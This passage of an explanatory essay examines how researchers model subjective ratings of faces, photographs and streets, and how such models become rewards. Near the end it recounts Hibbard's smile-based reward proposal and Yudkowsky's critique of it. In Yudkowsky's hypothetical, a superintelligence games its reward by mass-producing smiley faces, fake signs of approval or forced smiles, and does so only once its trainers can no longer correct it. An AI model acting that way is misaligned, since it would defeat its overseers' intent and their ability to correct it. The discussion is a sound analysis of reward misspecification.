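The differences for attractiveness and familiarity were statistically significant, but those for masculinity and age were not. Random error cannot explain the advantage of a person's own model, because error would make that model worse. The familiarity result also supports Peterson's explanation better than the small gap did. Other people's models had almost no effect on how familiar a face seemed, so an average across people would capture little. The groups were small, and participants' repeated judgments of familiarity correlated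 at only 0.29, but another experiment with a different generator found the same pattern for attractiveness and masculinity.

Modeling raters individually requires more judgments from each person. Albohn and colleagues recommend at least 300 per person, because the generated faces changed little after that. However, they compared those faces with the result of all 1,000 judgments, which included the first 300, so some similarity was guaranteed. The underlying directions were still changing towards the end.

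The models produce very different pictures of the same trait. Chicago Booth's article about the research, *Do You Look Trustworthy?*, describes one participant's trustworthy face as a smiling, middle-aged White woman with big eyes and another's as an older, fairly stoic-looking Asian woman.

Some of this variety may come from the question instead of the rater. In their last experiment, Albohn and colleagues asked participants whom they would trust to fix their car, watch their child or invest their money, and then had new participants rate the resulting faces. Ratings of trust with a child rose by 0.58 per unit for faces made with the childcare models, but fell by 0.39 for faces made with the car-repair models. Peterson and colleagues asked only how trustworthy a face looked, so raters had to decide what that meant. If some pictured a babysitter and others a mechanic, part of their disagreement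 came from answering different questions, and a more specific question would probably have reduced it.

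## Photographic beauty: from average scores to models of single raters

Computer scientists also train models to score how good a whole photograph looks, whatever its subject. People disagree about this *aesthetic* quality roughly as much as they do about attractive faces. Researchers first averaged the scores, which hid the disagreement, then trained networks to predict it, and later kept track of who gave each score. Average scores have probably had the largest effect outside research, because in 2022 a model trained mostly on them selected training pictures for the popular image generator Stable Diffusion.

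### Contest votes turned into "good" and "bad"

In *AVA*, Murray, Marchesotti and Perronnin (2012) collected about 255,000 photographs from DPChallenge, a website where photographers enter themed contests and score the entries from 1 to 10. Each photograph has between 78 and 549 votes, with an average of 210, so the mean scores are very stable. The votes for a typical photograph have a standard deviation of about 1.4, so the mean score from 210 votes has a standard error of 1.4/√210, or about 0.1 points.

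The dataset includes all the votes for each photograph, but to train their own classifier, Murray and colleagues only labeled photographs "high quality" if their average was above 5 and "low quality" if it was below. Many later researchers used the same split. It puts photographs averaging 4.95 and 5.05 in opposite classes, although another 210 voters could easily reverse their order.

Murray and colleagues left such borderline photographs out of the training set but kept them in the test set. For a given number of training photographs, accuracy rose as they removed a wider band of scores around 5. Earlier researchers had also removed borderline photographs from the test set, which makes a model look better than it is. One older collection contained only the top and bottom tenths of 60,000 photographs, and models classified more than 90% of it correctly.

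Removing photographs with middling averages may not remove the ones that divide people. An entry in the "Faceless" contest averaged 5.46 and therefore counts as high quality, but its votes had a variance of 5.27, more than twice the typical value. The comments suggest that many voters found it funny and that others may have found it rude. Murray and colleagues looked through examples and found that photographs with widely spread votes often had an unusual technique or subject.

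The votes also depend on the contest, because DPChallenge voters judged entries against a theme and against each other. Entries for "Despair", "Fear" and "Pain" averaged about 4.8, which puts the average entry on the "low quality" side. A model that sees only the photograph may therefore learn that gloomy pictures are bad.

### Predicting the whole spread of votes

In *NIMA*, Talebi and Milanfar (2017) trained a network at Google to predict the distribution of votes instead of the average. It outputs a probability for each score from 1 to 10, and its target is the share of voters who gave each score. This is a soft label, as in FER+, but here the categories are ordered.

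Cross-entropy, the usual loss for soft labels, ignores that order. Suppose everyone gives a photograph a 5. One network puts 10% of its probability on 5 and 90% on 6, and another puts 10% on 5 and 90% on 10. Both have the same cross-entropy, −log 0.1, although the first is nearly right. Talebi and Milanfar therefore used the *earth mover's distance*. If the two distributions are heaps of earth, it measures the least work needed to turn one heap into the other, so moving votes a long way costs more than moving them one step:

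EMD = ( (1/N) Σ |P(k) − Q(k)|ʳ )^(1/r)

Here N is the number of possible scores, P(k) is the share of voters who gave a score of k or less, and Q(k) is the network's prediction of that share. The sum runs over all scores k. Talebi and Milanfar set r to 2 for training because this makes optimisation easier. The distance is 0.28 for the first network above and 0.64 for the second.

The loss also distinguishes between photographs with the same average score. Suppose half the voters give photograph A a 5 and half give it a 6, while half give photograph B a 2 and half give it a 9. Both average 5.5. The table shows the share of voters at or below each score.

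| Score | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Photograph B | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Difference | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

Six of the differences are 0.5, so the distance is √(6 × 0.25/10), or 0.39. A network trained on averages would have no error if it output 5.5 for both photographs, but one trained with the earth mover's distance would have a loss of 0.39 if it predicted photograph A's votes for photograph B.

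The network predicted the average score much better than the spread of votes. For the best version, the rank correlation between predicted and actual values was 0.61 for the average but only 0.22 for the standard deviation. Sampling error is unlikely to be the main reason, because with 200 votes the measured standard deviation is typically off by only about 0.07. Talebi and Milanfar believe that the photographs people disagree about tend to be unconventional. If so, a network may have few similar examples to learn from.

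They also report that predicting all the votes improves the prediction of the average, but the choice of network could account for the improvement. Their best network outperformed the only earlier one with a published rank correlation, which reached 0.56. The smallest of their three networks, trained with the same loss, reached only 0.51.

### Pairs from the same rater

AVA records how many people gave a photograph each score but not who they were. Kong, Shen and colleagues kept an anonymous identifier for every rater in their own dataset, AADB, which they describe in *Photo Aesthetics Ranking Network with Attributes and Content Adaptation* (2016). They downloaded 10,000 photographs from Flickr, a photo-sharing website, and had five Mechanical Turk workers score each one from 1 to 5. They grouped the photographs into batches of ten, and the same five workers scored every photograph in a batch.

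To check the scores, they tested whether the raters of each batch agreed more than chance would predict. About 98% of the batches passed, and Kong and colleagues concluded that the scores were reliable. But the test only rules out that raters were answering independently. A better guide is their figure for Kendall's W, which runs from 0 for no agreement to 1 for identical rankings and averaged 0.532. For m raters, W implies an average rank correlation between two raters of

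(mW − 1)/(m − 1) = (5 × 0.532 − 1)/4 ≈ 0.42

Hönekopp found about the same for faces. By the Spearman–Brown formula, the average of five such raters has a reliability of 0.78, so the noise ceiling is about 0.88.

Kong and colleagues first trained a network to predict the average score, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. They then added a ranking loss, which compares the network's scores for two photographs, ŷᵢ and ŷⱼ. Apart from a constant factor, the loss for one pair is

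max(0, α − s(ŷᵢ − ŷⱼ))

where s is 1 if photograph i should rank at least as high as photograph j, and −1 otherwise. The loss is zero once the network puts the pair in the right order with a gap of at least α, which was 0.02 for AADB. If photograph i is the better one and the network gives the two 0.63 and 0.60, there is no loss. If it gives them 0.60 and 0.61, the loss is 0.02 + 0.01 = 0.03.

They chose the pairs in two ways. *Cross-rater* pairs could be any two photographs, ordered by their average scores. *Within-rater* pairs were photographs that the same person had scored. Suppose a generous rater gives a dull photograph a 4 and a strict rater gives a good one a 3. Comparing these scores puts the photographs in the wrong order. If each rater scores both photographs, the generous one might give the dull photograph a 4 and the good one a 5, while the strict one gives them a 2 and a 3.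 Both raters then put the photographs in the right order. Raters don't need to use the scale in the same way, as long as each uses it consistently.

The paper does not specify whether a within-rater pair is ordered by that person's own scores or by the averages. If the averages are used, the advantage comes only from the choice of pairs, since the averages for photographs in the same batch come from the same five people. In either case, the network gives each photograph one score for everybody, so it cannot match both raters when they put a pair in opposite orders.

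| Training | Rank correlation with average scores |
|---|---|
| Average scores only | 0.624 |
| With cross-rater pairs | 0.631 |
| With within-rater pairs | 0.645 |
| With both kinds of pair | 0.652 |

The total gain is 0.028, and about half of it may not come from the ranking loss, because the network reached 0.638 in another of the paper's comparisons with the weight of that loss set to zero. With 1,000 test photographs, each correlation also has a standard error of about 0.02, although comparisons on the same photographs are more precise. Raising the number of cross-rater pairs from two million to five million slightly lowered the result, so extra pairs do not explain the within-rater advantage. Keeping track of raters probably helped, but only a little. Further additions, including information on attributes such as lighting and colour harmony, brought the correlation to 0.678.

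Kong and colleagues compared the network with the raters, whose scores had a mean correlation of 0.674 with the average scores. They concluded that the network did slightly better than the typical rater but worse than the 42 people who had each scored more than 200 photographs, whose correlation was 0.711. However, each person's own score was one of the five in the average, which raised these correlations. Given a correlation of 0.42 between raters, one person's scores should correlate at only about 0.55 with the average of the other four. The network therefore beat individual raters by more than the paper suggests. As with faces, beating individuals is easier for a model that learns the average.

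### A component for each rater

Kalra and Peterson (2019), in *Photofeeler-D3*, went further and modeled each rater individually. Users of the company Photofeeler rate one another's dating photographs from 0 to 3 on how smart, trustworthy and attractive the person looks. The network turns a photograph into a list of numbers and learns another list for each rater. A small second network combines the two lists and predicts that rater's rating. To score a new photograph, the system predicts the ratings of 200 randomly chosen raters and averages them.

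Kalra and Peterson compared this with simpler targets on a set of about 25,000 photographs of men, rated for attractiveness.

| What the network learned to predict | Correlation with average votes |
|---|---|
| The average, as a number | 0.393 |
| The average, as one of ten classes | 0.475 |
| The distribution of votes | 0.513 |
| Each voter's own vote | 0.545 |

Many photographs had few votes, so their averages depended heavily on who happened to vote. A model that estimates how strict each voter is can discount a strict voter's low score. The system still outputs an average, and it uses what it learns about individual voters' tastes to estimate that average more accurately.

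The paper's claim that the network is as accurate as ten human votes is also based on an average over three questions. For attractiveness alone, the network was as accurate as five or six ordinary votes. It was only as accurate as about three votes that Photofeeler had corrected for each person's use of the scale and weighted by how predictable the voter was. Someone who gives every photograph a 1, for example, has a weight of zero. The company keeps the details of both methods secret.

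Personalized aesthetic models try to predict one person's scores, which is hard mainly because most people will rate only a few photographs. The models in *XPASS-Vis* (2026) start from a version of NIMA, learn from many users how preferences vary, and then adjust to a new user using 100 of that person's ratings. *PreferThinker* (2025) first predicts a profile of the user's preferences and then uses it to judge images. *Personalized Image Aesthetic Assessment via Preference-rich Sample Mining and Cohort Merging* (2026) focuses on photographs where the user disagrees with the consensus, and draws on models of users with similar taste.

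Goree, Khoo and Crandall, in *Correct for Whom?* (2023), tested an earlier personalized model on new people. They showed 165 participants pairs of AADB photographs and asked which they enjoyed more. Participants could also answer that they liked both, liked neither or found the two too different to compare. Scores computed from these choices correlated with the original AADB scores at only 0.27. Noise may explain much of the disagreement, since a typical photograph appeared in only about three of the new comparisons. The question had also changed, from how aesthetic a photograph is to how much people enjoy it.

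The original scores predicted between 29% and 58% of a participant's choices, with an average of 43%. Goree and colleagues took this range as evidence that the scores represent some people's taste much better than others', but the evidence is weak because each percentage is based on 80 pairs. If the scores had suited everyone equally well, chance would have produced a standard deviation of 5.5 percentage points, and the results for 165 people would have run from about 28% to 57%. This also makes it less surprising that age, gender, education and other demographic factors did not predict who would agree with the original scores.

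The personalized model's average accuracy stayed about the same after it adjusted to 20 pairs from each participant, but the standard deviation between people rose from 6.5 to 12.9 points. This result is harder to attribute to chance. The adjustment evidently raised accuracy for some people and lowered it for others. Twenty pairs may be too few to learn someone's taste, which would explain why newer methods ask for more ratings or draw on data from similar users.

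### Agreement on flaws and on beauty

In *An Image is Worth More than a Thousand Favorites*, Schifanella, Redi and Aiello (2015) wanted to find beautiful photographs on Flickr that hardly anyone had noticed. They collected at least five judgments, on a scale from "unacceptable" to "exceptional", for each of 10,800 photographs. Cronbach's alpha was between 0.71 and 0.80, which implies a correlation between two raters of roughly 0.3 to 0.45.

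In three of the four categories, ratings varied more for photographs that many Flickr users had marked as favourites, which were also rated more beautiful on average. Portraits and other pictures of people were the exception. Schifanella and colleagues suggest that people largely agree on what makes a picture unappealing, such as bad focus, but may not agree on what makes one exceptionally beautiful.

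This is plausible, but the evidence for it is indirect. The reported spread seems to cover all the ratings in a group of photographs, so it includes differences between photographs as well as between raters. The instructions also defined the lowest grades mainly by technical flaws and the highest partly by "high artistic value", which is harder to check. To take part, raters had to match the researchers' own grades on at least six of eight test photographs, which removed some disagreement in advance. In AVA, votes were more spread out for both the worst and the best photographs than for those in the middle of the scale.

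The Flickr study also found that aesthetic scores transfer poorly between datasets. Models trained on its own ratings had rank correlations of 0.34 to 0.54 with the ratings of new, little-known photographs, while models of the same design trained on AVA reached only 0.11 to 0.27. Kong and colleagues' network also transferred poorly, reaching 0.32 on AADB after training on AVA and 0.16 on AVA after training on AADB. Both the raters and the photographs differ between these datasets, so either could be responsible for the poor transfer.

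### How the LAION predictor chose training images

Aesthetic scores became much more influential when developers began using them to choose training data. LAION, a non-profit founded in 2021 by the German schoolteacher Christoph Schuhmann, had collected links to 5.86 billion captioned images on the web. *LAION-Aesthetics* (Schuhmann, 2022) describes how LAION picked out those with "high visual quality".

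OpenAI's CLIP network first turns each image into a list of numbers that captures much of its content and style. The predictor then multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds up the results. Schuhmann trained the first version on about 5,000 rated images. For the second, he combined AVA with two newer collections, LAION-Logos and Simulacra Aesthetic Captions (SAC), which consists of AI-generated images. More complicated models had slightly lower errors, but he chose this linear one because its rankings looked best to him and his colleagues.

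Taylor, Agnew and colleagues (2026), in *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment*, traced where the ratings came from.

| | AVA | SAC | LAION-Logos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images | 255,530 | 146,372 | 26,730 |
| Share of all training images | 60% | 34% | 6% |
| Average ratings per image | 210 | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| Who gave the ratings | DPChallenge voters | 294 AI enthusiasts | 18 AI enthusiasts |

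(Schuhmann gives a smaller figure of 15,000 logos.) The predictor is supposed to estimate how people would answer "How much do you like this image on a scale from 1 to 10?", but DPChallenge voters were judging entries in a themed contest. Most images in the other two collections have only one rating, and by Schuhmann's account each collection went into the training data once. One enthusiast's opinion of a generated picture could therefore count as much as the average of 210 votes. The 50 most active volunteers supplied 87% of the SAC ratings, so their tastes could well have affected the weights, whereas the tastes of thousands of raters would largely cancel out over so many images. SAC's documentation includes a warning that its raters were mostly Western AI developers and enthusiasts with a leaning towards fantasy and "nerdy" subjects.

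LAION then scored all 2.37 billion images with English captions and published those above various thresholds.

| Minimum score | Images kept | Share of the 2.37 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 4.5 | 1.2 billion | 51% |
| 5 | 600 million | 25% |
| 6 | 12 million | 0.5% |
| 6.5 | 625,000 | 0.03% |

The team behind Stable Diffusion, led by Robin Rombach and Patrick Esser, used the images scoring 5 or more to train its first version.

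### What the predictor favours and excludes

Taylor and colleagues mostly studied the much stricter threshold of 6.5, which other researchers often use for fine-tuning. Images were more likely than chance to pass it if their captions mentioned women, and less likely if their captions mentioned men or LGBTQ+ people. Mentions of Christians, Hindus or Buddhists were also over-represented among the images that passed, while mentions of Jews or Muslims were under-represented. Captions are only a rough guide to what an image shows, since people often leave out what they take for granted, such as a person being white.

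*Unmasking LAION-5B*, an audit of the faces in the starting collection, found that young adults, white people and men were overrepresented. If the captions reliably indicate who is in the images, the aesthetic filter shifts the gender balance toward women.

Taylor and colleagues also ran the predictor on art. Of 249,351 images from the Metropolitan Museum of Art in New York, 177 scored at least 6.5, and nearly all were paintings, prints or photographs by Western or Japanese artists. No African, Oceanian, Native American, Islamic, Egyptian or ancient West Asian work reached that score. In a second collection, mostly of modern Western art, 208 of 214 works by Edouard Cortès, a painter of French street scenes, scored at least 6.5, compared with one of 762 by Pablo Picasso and none of 4,968 abstract paintings.

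Taylor and colleagues call this an "imperial gaze" that judges art by white, Western tastes. They acknowledge that a preference for flat, realistic pictures may partly explain it, and from their own figures this seems to be a large part of the explanation. The median score was 4.71 for the department covering Africa, Oceania and the ancient Americas, and 4.72 for European sculpture and decorative arts. Greek and Roman art had the lowest median, at 4.29. The predictor seems to give low scores to photographs of objects wherever the objects come from. A filter with this tendency would still remove more art from cultures whose museum collections consist mainly of objects.

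The threshold of 5 that Stable Diffusion used excludes fewer works. Judging by the medians, more than half of Picasso's works and nearly half of the abstract paintings would pass. So would more than half of the museum's European paintings and of its photographs, but fewer than half of its Asian, Islamic or Egyptian works.

The audit traces these preferences partly to Schuhmann, who said in a video that he chose the type of model and the mix of datasets by his own taste. He did choose them that way, but the alternatives he rejected had nearly the same error, so they might have produced similar scores. The ratings are at least as likely a source, because most of the training images were photographs from a single English-language contest site. Schuhmann called the work ongoing and invited others to try different models and larger datasets. As of January 2026, LAION had not released a replacement.

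Developers have described the purpose of such scores differently. The predictor's documentation, *CLIP+MLP Aesthetic Score Predictor*, defines the score as "how much people like on average an image". The developer crowsonkb, in *simulacra-aesthetic-models*, recommends related models trained on SAC for the more modest purpose of removing "obviously poor quality images" before training. Average scores are reasonable for that purpose if people agree about blurred and badly lit pictures. But a threshold of 5 removed three quarters of LAION's English-captioned images, and it is hard to believe that all of them were obviously poor.

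The threshold of 6.5 keeps about one image in 3,800, so the choice is mostly among pictures with no obvious flaws, where personal taste probably matters more. Researchers still use that threshold to grade image generators, by counting how many of a model's pictures score above it. A generator can improve its score by producing more realistic street scenes and fewer abstract pictures, whether or not its users want that.

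## Comparisons and learned rewards: street scenes, smiling faces and Atari games

Raters use rating scales differently, so Kong and colleagues paired photographs that the same person had scored. Many researchers avoid the problem by asking raters for comparisons instead of scores. Researchers also use comparisons to train systems that act, because a model of people's choices can supply the reward that such a system learns from.

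### From scores to choices

In *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), the psychologist Louis Thurstone worked out how to turn comparisons into a scale. He supposed that an object, such as a specimen of handwriting, makes a slightly different impression each time someone looks at it. The impressions vary around a typical value, and the observer picks whichever specimen makes the better impression at that moment. The observer nearly always picks the same specimen when two are far apart in quality but often switches when they are close, so the share of choices each one receives indicates the distance between them.

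In the simplest version of the law, all specimens vary equally and independently. The distance is then √2 × z, where z is the point on a standard normal curve with the observed share of the area below it. According to *Louis Leon Thurstone in Monte Carlo*, researchers often use this version to analyse experiments on image quality.

The calculation needs no physical measurement of the objects, so it works for qualities that can't be measured physically. *The Measurement of Value* records that Thurstone also applied it to how serious people consider different offences. Without a physical measurement, however, there is nothing to check the answers against. Thurstone stated in *Three Psychophysical Laws* that the law uses proportions of similar judgments, not of "correct" ones, so his scale measures agreement and cannot establish validity.

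In 1952 Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published the formula that most developers now use. If images A and B have scores s_A and s_B, then

P(A chosen over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s_A − s_B)))

Equal scores give a probability of one half, and the probability approaches 1 as A's lead grows. Elo ratings in chess work in a similar way, with images in place of players. Solving for the gap between the scores gives

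s_A − s_B = log(P / (1 − P))

If 80% of raters choose A, the gap is log(80/20), or 1.39. If 55% choose A, it is log(55/45), or 0.20. Thurstone's simplest version gives 1.19 and 0.18 for the same votes. The units differ, but on both scales the larger gap is nearly seven times the smaller one. The choice between the two formulas therefore rarely matters much.

Score gaps also add up. If A beats B by 80 to 20 and B beats C by 80 to 20, A leads C by 2.77 and should win 94% of the votes against it. So developers can score thousands of images without showing raters every pair.

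To train a network, developers replace the list of scores with a function that computes a score from the image. The loss for each comparison is −log P, where P is the probability the model gave to the rater's choice. For the 80–20 vote, the average loss is 0.69 if the model gives both images the same score, 0.50 if their scores differ by 1.39, and 0.65 if they differ by 3. The loss is lowest when the model reproduces the split, as with the soft labels for emotions.

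Comparisons don't record absolute levels. A rater who picks the safer-looking of two streets may be afraid of both. Like rescaling, comparisons also discard any real differences between raters in how much they like the images overall.

### Divided crowds and circular majorities

Thurstone's law describes one observer who compares the same pair many times. Thurstone extended it to groups in which each person judges a pair once, but he assumed that the group "is not split in some curious way" by prejudices about particular features. Large image datasets nearly always rely on this extension.

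Suppose 100 people compare two portraits. In a divided crowd, 55 people firmly prefer A and 45 firmly prefer B. In an indifferent crowd, nobody cares much, and each person has a 55% chance of picking A. Both crowds are likely to vote about 55 to 45, which the Bradley–Terry model turns into a score gap of 0.20 between the portraits. A developer would conclude that the portraits are almost equally good. That fairly summarizes the indifferent crowd's view, but showing everybody portrait A would disappoint 45 people in the divided crowd.

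Asking everyone again, as in Hönekopp's experiments, would distinguish the two cases. People in the divided crowd would repeat their answers, while about half of those in the indifferent crowd would change theirs. A dataset with one vote per person does not allow this check.

The gap between two images' scores also doesn't measure how strongly raters feel. If 80% of raters very slightly prefer a brighter copy of a photograph, the brighter copy leads by 1.39, but a picture that delights 55% of raters and offends the rest leads by only 0.20.

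A different problem arises with three images and three equally large groups of raters:

| Group | Favourite | Second choice | Least liked |
|---|---|---|---|
| One third of raters | A | B | C |
| One third of raters | B | C | A |
| One third of raters | C | A | B |

Two thirds of the raters prefer image A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. Each rater ranks the images consistently, but the majority preferences form a cycle. A single score per image can't reproduce this cycle, because A would have to score above B, B above C, and C above A. The Bradley–Terry model fits these votes best by giving all three images the same score, which predicts an even split for each pair, although every actual vote is two to one. More raters from the same groups would not help, because the error comes from the model rather than a shortage of votes.

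How often such circles occur depends on the images as well as the raters. If one street is full of rubbish and another is lined with trees, almost everyone will rank them the same way. Circles are more likely among images of similar quality, where votes depend more on personal taste.

### Which street looks safer?

The best-known collection of image comparisons about cities began as an online game at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. In *The Collaborative Image of The City*, Salesses, Schechtner and Hidalgo (2013) showed volunteers two street photographs at a time and asked which place looked safer, more upper-class or more unique. The 4,136 photographs came from New York, Boston, Linz and Salzburg, and 7,872 people from 91 countries cast 208,738 votes. Researchers now call this dataset Place Pulse 1.0, and *Modeling Subjective Urban Perception with Human Gaze* (2026) calls it a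 milestone.

Salesses and colleagues scored each photograph from 0 to 10 by how often it won, with a correction for the strength of its opponents:

Q = (10/3) × (W + W̄ − L̄ + 1)

Here W is the share of comparisons that the photograph won, W̄ is the average share won by the photographs it beat, and L̄ is the average share lost by the photographs that beat it. A photograph that wins half its comparisons against typical opponents scores about 5.

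The researchers checked the scores by comparing separate halves of the votes. They call the result inter-rater reproducibility, but it measures how reliable the average is, not how much individual raters agree.

They also compared the scores with real events, which few studies in this field can do. In New York, perceived safety was related to the number of homicides in a postal district after they controlled for income, population, area and age. The judgments therefore contain some information about danger, at least at the district level, but this doesn't show that they are reliable for a particular street.

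Dubey, Naik and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Learning the City*, expanded the game into Place Pulse 2.0, with 110,988 Google Street View images from 56 cities in 28 countries. Between 2013 and 2016, 81,630 volunteers made 1,169,078 comparisons, choosing the place that looked safer, livelier, more boring, wealthier, more depressing or more beautiful. Safety received the most comparisons, 370,134, but each image appeared in only about seven of them. The ranking method that researchers used for the earlier game needs 24 to 36 comparisons per image to give stable scores.

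Dubey and colleagues therefore skipped the separate scores and trained a network on the pairs. One part takes both images together and predicts the winner. Another part gives each image its own score, and training penalizes scores that put a pair in the wrong order. The best version predicted 73.5% of the choices about safety, where guessing would get 50%. Accuracy for the other questions ranged from 62.8% for "depressing" to 70.3% for "lively", and tended to be higher for questions with more training votes.

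A network that only compared pairs, without scoring individual images, reached 65.3%. Such a network could in principle learn circular preferences (A over B, B over C, C over A), so its lower accuracy suggests that these were not a major feature of the data. Dubey and colleagues also report that people's choices in the earlier game were highly transitive, meaning they seldom formed such circles. But random pairs of streets from around the world often differ a lot, which makes it easier to choose consistently.

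Whether 73.5% is good depends on how far people agree. The noise ceiling here is the share of choices that a perfect model of the shared opinion would predict. If scores and errors follow normal distributions, and two raters' impressions of single images correlate at r, the ceiling is

½ + arcsin(√r)/π

With r = 0.45, about the figure for the Tel Aviv faces, the ceiling is 73%. The true ceiling would be slightly higher, because Dubey and colleagues left out the 13% of comparisons in which the volunteer called the places equal. Allowing for that, the raters' judgments must correlate at about 0.37 or more for the network to have reached 73.5% accuracy. If the correlation is only 0.37, the network cannot improve, but if it is 0.6, the ceiling is about 82% and the network could still improve a lot. Researchers could measure the correlation by showing a sample of pairs to many people.

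The test was also easier than it sounds, because Dubey and colleagues randomly divided comparisons rather than images between training and testing. Most test images had therefore already appeared in training, paired with other images. They also ran the network on six new cities, including Seoul and Durban, but had no human votes there and could only say that the results looked sensible.

As with impressions of character, a network trained on one quality also predicted others. The safety network predicted 67.7% of the choices about liveliness, compared with 70.3% for the network trained on liveliness. Safety and beauty scores computed from the networks' choices shared 83% of their variance. Among the failures, Dubey and colleagues list highways through forest that the safety network scored as very safe. It may have learned to give greenery high scores, since people often associate greenery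 with both safety and beauty.

### Differences between the people who chose

Dubey and colleagues did not ask the volunteers for their age or gender, because data from the earlier game had shown no influence of age, gender or location on people's preferences. They took this to show "no significant cultural bias in the dataset". But the earlier game covered only four cities in two countries, which is weak evidence for a collection spanning six continents. Even if groups have the same average opinion, the individuals within them may disagree.

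The volunteers were also unrepresentative of the world's population. The researchers recruited them through press coverage and through Facebook advertisements aimed at English speakers interested in subjects such as online games, architecture and urban planning. More than half of the volunteers came from the United States or India. Over 6,000 people made only one comparison each, and one person made 7,168.

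Quintana, Gu and colleagues (2025) collected the missing information in *Global urban visual perception varies across demographics and personalities*. They recruited 1,000 people in Chile, the Netherlands, Nigeria, Singapore and the United States, balanced by demographic group, and had them compare 400 street images on ten qualities. Gender produced more significant differences than any other characteristic, and groups differed most often on safety. Across all five countries combined, men and women judged safety differently. In the United States, people with low incomes also judged it differently from everyone else.

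The researchers could compare demographic groups on ten qualities, by five characteristics, in five countries and overall, but they found significant differences in only eight cases. With so many possible tests, a few of these differences could be due to chance. The gender difference in perceived safety is more credible than most, because earlier studies also found one and Parkinson and colleagues saw it in Huddersfield. Participants in Chile and Singapore showed no significant demographic differences.

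Quintana and colleagues also tested a model trained on Place Pulse 2.0. Its median scores were 15% higher than the participants' for safety, 70% higher for beauty, and up to 32% lower for negative qualities such as "boring". They concluded that models trained on global data overestimate positive qualities and need local correction.

Another possible explanation is that comparisons don't measure an absolute level. The participants compared the 400 images only with one another, so their scores centre on about 5 however attractive the streets are. The model learned its scale from the 110,988 images of Place Pulse. If the 400 images look better than the average Place Pulse image, a perfectly accurate model would score them higher than the participants did on the positive qualities and lower on the negative ones, which is the pattern Quintana and colleagues found. To separate the two explanations,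 they would need people to compare images from one collection with images from the other.

### Happy faces as a reward

A street score can mislead a planner, but it doesn't change the street. In *reinforcement learning*, however, a machine receives a score as a *reward*, a number it learns to make as large as possible through its actions. It can therefore learn to seek out or create whatever scores highest.

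Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, proposed an early version of a learned reward in *Super-intelligent Machines* (2001). He argued that fixed laws could not keep very intelligent machines safe, because laws are ambiguous and a clever machine would find loopholes. He wanted to give machines a kind of love for people instead. Developers would first build "relatively simple machines" that learn to recognise happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language. They would then build the result permanently into more complex machines, which would receive a positive reward when people were happy and a negative one when they were not.

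Hibbard saw a danger in averaging people's happiness, because a machine that maximised the average might benefit from the deaths of unhappy people. He suggested basing the machine's values on a mother's love, since a mother values each child and gives the most attention to the one who needs it most.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, then at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, criticised the proposal in a 2006 draft book chapter. He asked whether a superintelligent machine with this reward would leave the galaxy "tiled with tiny molecular pictures of smiley-faces". Such pictures would be much easier to mass-produce than happy people, and the machine would get more reward from them if its built-in recogniser counted them as smiles.

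The two men argued about this by email in June 2006, under the heading *Re: Two draft papers*. Hibbard objected that any superintelligence would recognise expressions better than people do and would not mistake a drawing for a person. In *Reply to AIRisk* (2006), he called the scenario contradictory because it assumed a machine clever enough to control the galaxy but too stupid to tell a smiley from a human face.

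Yudkowsky replied that telling two things apart is different from classifying them as people want. Any computer can detect that a drawing and a photograph are different images. Whether a recogniser counts both as smiles depends on the rule it has learned, and more than one rule can fit the same labels. The table adapts his example.

| Images | Raters' label | Rule "a smiling person" | Rule "a smile shape on anything face-like" |
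|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs of smiling people | Smile | Smile | Smile |
| Photographs of frowning people | No smile | No smile | No smile |
| Cats, boats and cars | No smile | No smile | No smile |
| Tiny molecular smiley-faces | None, because no rater saw any | No smile | Smile |

Both rules match every label in the training set, so the labels would not favour one rule over the other even if the raters agreed unanimously and gave the same answers a year later. Measures of agreement cover only the images that people have judged, so even perfect agreement cannot determine the right label for an image that no rater has seen.

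In a later post, *Magical Categories*, Yudkowsky illustrated how many rules are possible. A black-and-white image of 256 by 256 pixels has 65,536 pixels, so there are 2^65,536 possible images and 2^(2^65,536) ways to divide them into smiles and non-smiles. Labels for a few thousand photographs still leave a vast number of these rules possible. Which of them a network learns depends on its design and training method.

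The argument shows that labels cannot guarantee that a network will learn the right rule, but not that it will learn an absurd one. Hibbard answered that people depend on shared classifications all the time, and that a machine rewarded for agreeing with people would learn to classify as they do. He pointed out that people clearly agree that a smiley is not a human being. Developers could solve the problem for drawings by adding them to the training set with the label "no smile", but they would also have to think of every other substitute.

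The charge of contradiction is weak against the 2001 proposal, in which a simple, fixed recogniser determines the reward for a more complex system. The complex system could understand that people do not regard smileys as happy and still be rewarded for making them. Yudkowsky added that nobody would correct the error in time. While the system was weak, it could not make vast numbers of smileys, so its trainers would never see it try. By the time it could, the smileys would far outweigh the trainers' frowns in its reward.

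Hibbard had changed his design by then. In a 2004 paper he proposed that machines should keep learning to recognise people and their happiness, with people's agreement as the reward for correct recognition. He told Yudkowsky that he no longer supported permanent, built-in recognition. Continued learning is an improvement, because raters can judge new cases as they appear. Yudkowsky saw no relevant difference, since instead of smiles the machine could manufacture signs of agreement, such as tiny speakers that call out "Good job!"

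He also objected that even a machine that identified human smiles perfectly could earn its reward by fixing people's faces in a permanent smile. The difference between expressed and felt emotion has much higher stakes here than in a job interview.

Hibbard later moved closer to some of these concerns. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (Hibbard, 2014) credits Yudkowsky as a leading voice in warning about instructions that leave out social norms. The book still holds that machines should learn human values statistically, because people cannot write them down as rules. It also argues that preferences must be complete and transitive to identify a best outcome. The circular majorities above fail that condition, although each rater's own preferences meet it.

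### Learning a reward from short clips

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), by researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, showed that a reward learned from people's comparisons could train a modern neural network. The researchers used simulated robots and Atari video games, which already have a programmed reward, such as the distance covered or the points scored. They hid this reward from the system during training and used it afterwards to measure how well the system had done. Models that judge beauty can't be checked this way, because beauty has no programmed reward.

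Three processes run at the same time:

1. The system acts in the game or simulation, and learns to increase the reward that a second network, the *reward model*, predicts.
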